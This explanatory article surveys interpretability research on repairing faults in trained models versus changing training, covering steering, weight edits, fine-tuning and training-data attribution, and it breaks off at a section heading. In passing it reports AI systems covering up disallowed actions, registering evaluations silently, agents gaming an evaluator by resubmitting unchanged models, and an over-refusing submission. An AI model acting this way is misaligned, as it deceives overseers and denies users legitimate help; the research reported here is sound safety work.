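# Debugging a Trained Model versus Training Its Components to Work Correctly

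## Faults inside trained models and the two ways to act on them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. Developers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules by studying the computations inside the network. When they trace a bad behaviour to part of a network, developers can either repair that network, roughly as a programmer debugs code, or change the training so that the next network never develops the faulty part. Researchers do not yet know whether the second approach is feasible or what trade-offs it would involve.

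### How training works

Training runs in small steps. First comes the forward pass: the network takes an input and computes an output from it, layer by layer, with its current weights θ. A loss function then turns the output into a single number L, which is higher the worse the output is. For a language model the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0; one that gave it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Next, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient ∇L, which lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

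θ ← θ − η∇L

where η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this on fresh examples, often millions of times. The loss depends only on the output. Any internal route to the same output earns the same loss.

Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on an enormous body of text. Developers call the later stages post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example responses of the kind the developers want. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. In its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a fixed copy of the starting model as the baseline. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes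 high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Components and their faults

A component is any part of a network that researchers can assign a function to. It can be a neuron, an attention head (which moves information between positions in a text), a block of parameters, or something more spread out, such as a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges.

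Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, suit this kind of analysis because each attention module and each block of neurons (an MLP) adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling between layers, the activations at a given layer (the numbers the network has computed by that point) are the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier modules. Researchers can therefore examine what a single module contributed.

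Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain, a thin tube, into the chest, so many of the X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show patients who already have a drain. The classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. It will then do well on test images from the same archive but miss the untreated patients, whom the hospital wanted to find. To locate this fault in a component, researchers have to show that the component responds to drains and that altering its activation changes the classifier's decision. They need the second test because a network can register a drain without using it. The classifier's reliance on the drain is how much its decision would change if the drain were absent.

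Researchers mainly use four tools for this work. One is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that they train to read a concept from activations. Here it would learn to tell images with drains from images without them. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which activations shift when the concept is present. The simplest way to compute one is the difference of means, which is the average activation over inputs with the concept minus the average over inputs without it.

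Single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way around this. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active features drawn from a large set. Researchers can often describe these features in words. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic, its researchers typically start with transcripts that show worrying behaviour, look for the important active features, and then use them as probes on other transcripts. This is unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

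Steering means adding a multiple of a concept direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs and observing what changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention heads in which features for harm and refusal together reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The result is preliminary, and one can dispute whether withholding an answer from someone who announces a harmful plan is a fault. Still, the researchers identified a component, proposed a mechanism, and largely reversed the behaviour by intervening, as a diagnosis should.

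### Why training leaves wrong mechanisms in place

The drain detector survives because the training objective does not penalize it. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several internal mechanisms satisfy the objective equally well. Which one the model learns then depends on other factors, such as which signal is easier to pick up.

A toy version of the classifier has two internal signals and adds them into a score, a × lung + b × drain, where a positive score means "collapsed". The lung signal is +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one. The drain is a sharp, bright line, so its signal is stronger, at +3 when present and −3 when absent. In the training images the two always go together. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its signal, so if both weights start at zero, b stays at 3a throughout training. A treated patient then scores a + 3b = 10a. An untreated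 patient with a collapsed lung scores a − 3b = −8a, so the classifier labels the lung healthy.

A classifier that ignored the drain and gave the lung signal a weight of 10a would have the same loss on every training image. The two classifiers would also score the same on a held-out test set from the same archive. In real archives, the drain and the lung signal don't overlap perfectly, and each untreated patient pushes the weights towards the lung, though only weakly if there are few such patients.

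Text contains far more accidental pairings than X-rays do. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, lists some of the unintended signals in any body of text: how often words and phrases occur, hints about which strings to memorise verbatim, and correlations between concepts that merely happen to appear together. A large network learns these along with what it is meant to learn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, borrows a phrase from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built".

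### Repairing the model or changing the training

Once the hospital's engineers had located the drain detector, they could silence it, subtract the drain direction from the activations, or train the classifier a little further on X-rays of untreated patients. These repairs are usually quick and don't require retraining from scratch. Their weakness is that the rest of the network developed alongside the fault. In the toy classifier, setting b to zero gives every patient the correct sign, but the score shrinks to a tenth. A real network may have a poor lung detector or none, because detecting the drain had already reduced the loss for most of training.

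The other course is to intervene during training, through the data, the activations, the parameter updates, the reward, the loss or the architecture. If this works, the network can no longer rely on the drain and has to learn about lungs. This requires at least part of another training run, and somebody must know about the fault beforehand, usually from having found it in an earlier model. The classifier could also learn to rely on some other incidental feature of the archive, such as a mark that one ward's X-ray machine leaves on its images.

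An early statement of this second approach is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written in 2019 by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger drafted the account after long exchanges with Olah but stressed that it was an interpretation. It gives several ways interpretability could make AI safer and ranks auditing first. In an audit, developers inspect the model before release and, if it has learned the wrong thing, throw it away and try again. Auditing alone does not show them what to do differently on the second attempt.

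The next two ideas on the list do bear on that. Under what Olah called deliberate design, researchers would improve models by understanding why they work, instead of trying many techniques on benchmarks to see which score well. Olah compared the current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has seen only such bridges may not realise what to worry about in a bigger one, whereas someone who has seen a structural analysis will notice when it is missing. Feedback on process is more direct. Developers would put interpretability into the loss or the reward, scoring a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. Olah and coauthors had already warned that a model under such pressure may learn only to look right when examined with the interpretability tool.

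Hubinger also raised with Olah the objection that the work would speed up AI development, because better-understood models would be more capable. Olah agreed that it probably would. He was betting that if deliberate design could beat automated search for better architectures, the change in how the whole field worked would be worth the acceleration.

In February 2026 Goodfire turned these ideas into a research programme called "intentional design". Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which receives no correction while it runs. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. Goodfire wants to close the loop by identifying what the model is about to learn from each example and then choosing which parts to keep.

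Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the arithmetic but also produces a model that always talks like a pirate. To predict these effects, Goodfire takes the gradient at the residual stream and computes its inner product with the direction of each SAE feature at each token. It multiplies each result by the feature's activation, then averages over the text. This produces a labelled list of what the update would affect. The list includes arithmetic and pirate speech, along with encouraging language and "transitional phrases beginning with So", which nobody intended to teach. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and drop the rest. Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written constitution could eventually make that choice for every example.

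Goodfire concedes that methods that need fewer resources would solve the pirate problem, such as DPO on matched solutions with and without the accent. It claims that intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data and working on each example inside the training loop. The company also reports that the most obvious implementation, deleting the pirate component from the gradient, fails if the training data still contain pirate speech, because the network learns to represent it another way. Goodfire concludes that a method should not work against gradient descent, and says that some algorithms follow this rule.

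Goodfire says its techniques currently shape "relatively simple behaviors": learning selectively, unlearning, speeding up generalisation and rewiring small circuits. It expects most of the early benefit in post-training, when the model already has most of its internal structure and the tools have something to interpret. It also notes that the functions of components drift as training continues, so a label that was right at the start of a run may be wrong by the end. Repair faces this problem to a lesser degree. Because Goodfire is a company arguing for its own line of work, its essay is better evidence of the programme's aims than of its success.

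### How complete a diagnosis can be

Both courses depend on a diagnosis, and the largest interpretability teams now aim for less complete ones. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. Anthropic's team described a similar move a year later. Its long-term agenda had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

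The change is partly due to greater need. Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real targets and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone has to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs are a poorer guide to the causes of their behaviour. The tools for such investigations have also improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes registered that it was being evaluated without saying so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings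 with independent methods. Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text in its production monitors, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Researchers still cannot be sure that an analysis has missed nothing. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and leave others undiscovered, which makes it hard to say whether the known pathway is sufficient for the behaviour. In their example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that refusal depends on that direction alone. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of a single token, whereas many worrying behaviours unfold over thousands. Even a confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control, since other components sometimes compensate when researchers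 disable one.

Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that the field misread its early evidence and that individual neurons are mostly legible. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also find neurons sparse, describable and predictable in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact shares depend on what counts as one job.

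If the estimate holds up, naming the parts of a network will become much easier. Engineers will still need to work out which parts jointly produce a given behaviour to know whether a repair is complete or whether a change to training prevents every way of producing that behaviour. For now, engineers who have found a drain neuron know of one component to remove or keep from forming, but they cannot rule out that others do the same job.

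## Fixing a fault after training

Engineers who find a fault in a finished model can suppress the faulty concept each time the model runs, edit the weights that produce it, or train the model further on examples of good behaviour. Suppression and editing require some knowledge of the model's internals, but further training can start from a description of the behaviour alone, which makes it the main alternative to interpretability for repairing models.

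### Suppressing a concept while the model runs

Inference-time suppression is steering that developers leave switched on whenever the model is in use. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reproduced a well-known version that aims to make a language model more truthful. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads. They ran it on questions followed by true or false answers, trained a probe on each head to tell the two apart, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads they computed the difference of means between true and false answers. Then, as the model wrote, they shifted the output of each selected head at every token:

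o ← o + αθ

where o is the head's output, θ is the concept direction, scaled by how much the activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength of the intervention. Adding a direction that points towards true answers is the same as subtracting one that points towards false ones.

To suppress a concept, developers need contrasting examples and a place to intervene, but they don't need to know how the model computes the concept or what later layers do with it. The extra computation is trivial, but the strength α is hard to set, since a small value changes little and a large one disturbs whatever else depends on those activations. Wang and Veitch scored answers on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a true answer that tells the user nothing scores zero. Suppression doesn't change the weights, so the fault returns when anyone runs the model without the extra step. Suppression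 is simplest in models that give each concept its own unit, because developers can set that unit to zero.

### Editing the weights

A weight edit makes the change permanent. The simplest edit stops a component from adding a concept to the residual stream. Suppose the component ends by multiplying its internal activations h by a matrix W, so that it adds Wh to the stream, and let v be a concept direction of length 1. The amount of the concept in the output is the single number vᵀWh, and the part of the output that lies along v is v times that number. Subtracting this part for every possible h gives a new matrix:

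W′ = W − vvᵀW

Because vᵀv = 1, vᵀW′ = vᵀW − vᵀW = 0. The edited component can no longer write anything along v, whatever its input.

Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix W with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). The input h = (1, 1) gives the output (5, 5), which contains 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units of the concept. The matrix vvᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so W′ has rows (3.2, −2.4) and (−2.4, 1.8). The same input now gives (0.8, −0.6), which contains 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 units.

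Suppose that a second, harmless concept has the direction (1, 0). The input (1, 0) used to produce 5 units of it. After the edit the output is (3.2, −2.4), so only 3.2 units remain. The edit has unintentionally removed 36% of the harmless concept because the two directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability. Engineers also have to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that encodes the input, or the unedited components will keep writing along v. The calculation takes very little time and adds no computation when the model runs.

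Other edits replace a piece of information instead of deleting a direction. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the usual method, which treats an MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. The key k is the pattern of activations at the last token of a name, such as "Lionel Messi", and W maps it to a value u that carries facts about the person, so Wk = u. To move Messi from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami, the editor uses gradient descent to find a value u* that makes the model give the new answer, then computes a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k ≈ u*. This method works only when the fault is one wrong association with a known subject and a known correct answer, so it can't fix a habit of flattering users, which has no single subject to use as the key.

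### Training further on good behaviour

Developers can also continue training the model with SFT, preference training or RL. They need to describe the fault well enough to write or score examples, and the gradient then determines which weights change. This takes more data and computation than an edit, and the model may overfit to the correction and lose unrelated knowledge.

A common way to limit both is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Wang and Veitch trained such an adapter on pairs of true and false answers. It balanced truthfulness and informativeness far better than steering had.

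### Whether the location of a fault shows where to repair it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption that a fault should be repaired in the layer that holds it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could already complete correctly. To locate each fact by causal tracing, they added random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model lost the answer, and then copied activations from an undisturbed run back in, a few layers at a time. If the right answer became likely again, those layers carried the fact. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to insert a false answer at one layer after another, and measured how much that answer's probability rose as a share of the possible rise.

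The tracing results did not predict where edits would work. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and other variants of the task, but tracing never explained more than about an additional 3% of the variance. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other measures of success, including whether the edit survived a rephrased prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one place can override what the model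 has stored in another.

Later work has mostly strengthened the result. Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at a given set of heads by training on preference pairs and allowing changes only at those heads. At the 16 heads their probes had selected, the edit worked about as well as unrestricted training, but it often worked equally well at 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was enough. None of the five had an accurate probe. The choice of heads seems to matter more for a crude intervention than for an optimised one, since plain difference-of-means steering had worked clearly better at the selected heads than at random ones.

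*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) found a similar gap between locating a change and reproducing it. The study fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on three subjects and then copied activations from each fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the activations of five of the 408 components recovered 93% of the improvement on general-knowledge questions and all of it on biomedical ones, but only 34% on mathematics problems. Yet adapters on the blocks ranked as most important did not clearly beat adapters of the same size on random blocks. They were ahead on two subjects by less than the variation between runs, and behind on mathematics. The comparison puts localisation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the block ranking used only attention heads even though MLPs were among the most important components. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning also came from learning when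 to stop writing.

Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the same region as in ordinary language models, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Edits worked best in roughly that region, but the match was loose enough that the researchers still chose the layers by trying them. Diagnosing the editing procedure proved more useful. Edits failed when the new answer was several tokens long, and Park and Jo traced this to the procedure optimising the edit only for a completely blank answer, although the model also processes half-filled answers during generation. Including those in the optimisation restored most of the lost performance.

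*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that mechanistic knowledge can improve a repair. Guo and colleagues also found that edits at locations chosen by tracing effects on the output did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse. But they had a more detailed account of how models recall an athlete's sport. Some MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues used probes to find the layers where the sport first becomes readable, and fine-tuned only the MLPs there. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits had fewer side effects and held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. The method depends on knowing the stages of the computation. Researchers had worked these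 out by hand for this kind of fact, but nobody has a comparable account of sycophancy or deception.

### Why repairs fail

A repair can fail because other components do the same job. Suppose two components in the toy X-ray classifier share the drain's weight of 3a, with 2a in one and a in the other, and engineers silence the stronger one. The drain signal for an untreated patient is −3, so the remaining component still contributes a × (−3) = −3a. The collapsed lung contributes only +a, which makes the total −2a, and the classifier still labels the lung healthy. In a real network, a component that had little effect before the repair may also take over once engineers disable another. Barez and colleagues warn about this kind of compensation. The five interchangeable heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment show that many places can control a behaviour, though not that many already do. One successful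 edit therefore cannot prove that the engineers have found the only cause.

Side effects come from the kind of overlap shown in the numerical example above. The lookup-table edit has them too, because any other name whose key resembles Messi's will also retrieve a slightly different value. People who edit models therefore test whether facts about similar subjects have changed. Further training can have even wider effects, because the loss on the new examples doesn't limit how the model's behavior changes on other inputs. Developers usually add ordinary text or instructions to the training data to preserve the model's other behavior.

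Later training can also bring a fault back. Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training restored knowledge or tendencies that developers had removed, and one in which examples in the prompt were enough. Other researchers recovered the original answers to edited facts from intermediate layers or by rephrasing the question. These results make sense if the repair kept the stored information from reaching the output but did not erase it. To test for this, Guo and colleagues retrained edited models on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned. When the edits were to the lookup layers, the other facts returned more slowly or not at all.

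### The case for repair

Many of these weaknesses matter less if a repair is quick to make and easy to undo. Developers can switch steering off at once, detach an adapter, or restore an edited matrix from a saved copy. Park and Jo changed 500 facts in a single batch. Asiaee's adapters had 0.1% to 1.2% as many parameters as the model. If such a repair fails, the developers have lost hours and still have the original model, whereas a failed change to pretraining can waste the whole run. A repaired model also keeps most of the properties its developers have already tested, while another training run may introduce new faults.

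Speed also lets developers try hundreds of repairs and keep the best one, and AI agents can now do the trying.

### Training away ten faults from their descriptions

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open models.

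| Fault | Behaviour to reduce | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Contradicting its own neutral answer under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
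| Hallucination | Adding claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writing differently about people because of their group | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Disclosing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursuing a proxy instead of what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the knowledge to do so | Olmo-3-7B |

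Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submit the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could not see the test questions or train on a stronger model's answers. On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator measured what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. The method's final score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it would be zero if the method failed to improve even one benchmark.

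The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their advantage when they were used to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model to try for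 a better score. None of the reported results came from these 39.

After the repairs, scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test was so small that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking.

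Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score in the audits to 65% in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples. The released model scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audits covered only the ten faults.

### How far a description from outside can go

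These results suggest that developers can often reduce a well-described fault through training without knowing its mechanism. Most of the agents' methods were ordinary SFT or preference training, and 74% used the model's own outputs for training data. The most successful method against deception, which closed 82% of the gap, used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

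But the agents did use some information about the models' internals. The deception method changed only the attention weights, because earlier research had placed factual knowledge in the MLPs. About a quarter of all methods used steering, and in the sycophancy experiment 74% did. The best method there steered a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained the original to match the copy's next-token probabilities. When Chen and colleagues allowed only SFT, the best result fell from 26.4% of the gap to between 4.5% and 6%. When they allowed SFT and matching to an unsteered frozen copy, it was 18.7%. Each condition was a single run and the restrictions ruled out more than steering, so the difference between 18.7% and 26.4% is only weak evidence that internal information helped. That information was also far short of a mechanistic account. It was a concept direction, which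 the agents could compute from contrasting examples without knowing how the model used it.

The description has to cover a lot. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. In a larger experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission would have won if the researchers had not measured refusals. It scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable submission, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

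A model that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts is a harder case. Barez and colleagues argue that training and testing on behaviour are not robust against this sort of deception. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected models that showed more signs of noticing an audit, but they checked only what the models wrote. The activations of Claude Opus 4.6 had already suggested that a model can register a test without mentioning it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, raises the broader worry that, in research people find hard to judge, automated work could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults with established benchmarks.

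So far, interpretability has shown only a small advantage where no good description exists, which is where it might be expected to help. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules, then asked an AI agent to predict further decisions from ten examples. When the models' explanations of their rules were accurate, internal tools added nothing to asking the models. When the explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

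Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive RL on other tasks. A fault that training has only covered up would likely return under those conditions. A successful repair also does not explain how the fault arose. If the cause is in the training data, the next model trained on the same data may well develop the same fault.

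## Tracing a fault to the training data

If a fault comes from the training data, developers can prevent it in the next model by changing the data, but first they have to know which examples the model learned it from. In the X-ray archive, these are easy to identify because the model learned about drains from the images that show them. Preference datasets are harder to search because they contain hundreds of thousands of pairs of responses, and the two responses in a pair differ in many ways unrelated to the fault.

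The most direct way to trace a fault to training examples is to remove some of them, retrain the model, and see whether the fault disappears. Testing every example separately would take as many training runs as there are examples. Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect, a task known as training data attribution, and retrain only to check the estimates.

### Estimating the effect of one example

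The classical estimate is the influence function, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write as

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training example, ∇L(z) is the gradient of its loss, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a sycophantic answer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. A positive influence means that giving z more weight in training would increase the behaviour.

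The simplest approximation leaves out H. Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇φ = (2, −1) and ∇L(z) = (−3, 1). A training step on z moves the weights by −η∇L(z) = η(3, −1). This changes φ by η(2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1)) = 7η, so training on z strengthens the behaviour.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Even the approximations require a gradient for every training example, and their accuracy depends on how much computation they use. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) compares estimated effects with the changes in loss measured by retraining. For one common method, keeping more of each gradient improved the match on all three models tested, up to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, but made the calculation much slower.

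Concept directions can reduce the computation needed to trace a fault. An influence score based on a single test answer tends to pick out training examples that share the answer's wording, so Kowal and colleagues replaced φ with the model's activation along a concept direction. This change alone didn't reduce the computation, but they showed that a few further approximations reduce the formula to a simple filter that needs no gradients and scores each example by how far its activations lie along the direction. However, the filter also gives high scores to text the model would already have written, from which it has little left to learn.

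The methods were tested by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half was material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every case. The gradient method with a concept direction did best, and the low-compute filters often matched ordinary influence functions. However, finding some of the bad examples is much easier in these datasets, where half are bad by design, than in a real dataset.

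### Finding the pairs behind a change in behaviour

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a search in data that nobody had tampered with. The model was OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models' training data. OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards complied with them if they also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

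The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two versions behaved differently and ran both versions' answers through the pre-DPO model. They averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for the change that DPO had caused. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the average activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen response, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. The top-ranked pairs had prompts requesting explicit or degrading content, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

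Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful compliance by 63% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following or needless refusal. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing those from the four most problematic models cut harmful compliance the most, by 84%.

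| What the score is based on | Kowal and colleagues, 1,000 examples | Goodfire, 378,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1,161 seconds | 128 GPU-hours, about $320 |
| Activations along a direction | 57 seconds | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| A language model's reading of the text | Not tested | $500 |

The cheapest method was also the most effective when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, although the other two did better when Goodfire removed only a small number. The cheapest method's $30 cost does not include building the probe.

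### Predicting what a model will learn from a dataset

These methods start from a fault somebody has already noticed. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find faults before running DPO. They studied a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been through SFT but not DPO, and Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for OLMo 3.

The idea is that if a concept is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, DPO will probably strengthen it. A simple count over the whole dataset can mislead, because chosen responses may just be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The method therefore compares each group of pairs with the rest of the dataset. The version that starts from response features works as follows:

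1. Run an SAE with about 65,000 features on both responses of every pair, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. An SAE often splits a broad concept such as refusal into many narrow features, and this step puts them back together. It produced 814 feature clusters.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 groups by subject. For this step, add up the activity in the two responses and ignore which one is the chosen response.
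4. Score every pair on every feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score u is the average over the cluster.
5. For each group of pairs B and each feature cluster R, compute the difference score: Δ = (mean u inside B) − (mean u outside B).
6. Split the dataset in half and discard any result whose sign differs between the halves. Rank the rest by the smaller of their two half-dataset effects.

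Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features and a group contains 400 pairs about crimes in fiction. In 200 of the pairs, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. The refusal activates six of the ten features, and the chosen response activates none, so u = −0.6. In the other 200, both responses comply and u = 0. The group's mean is therefore −0.3. If the mean elsewhere is +0.02, then Δ = −0.32, and the researchers would predict that DPO will make the model refuse less often in such stories. Step 3 ignores the labels because grouping pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have guaranteed large differences within groups.

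A second version starts by grouping the features that appear in prompts. It then selects the pairs whose prompts express a given group most strongly and computes how their responses differ from those in the other pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. In both versions, a language model writes a short description of each cluster so that people can browse the results.

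To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The feature-first predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), while the prompt-first predictions accounted for 58%. The prompt-first predictions probably did worse because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

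An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before training, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from the training data, and the same SAE was used for both the predictions and the measurements. If DPO changed something that the SAE does not represent, neither the predictions nor the measurements would include that change.

### Weaker refusals after training on Dolci

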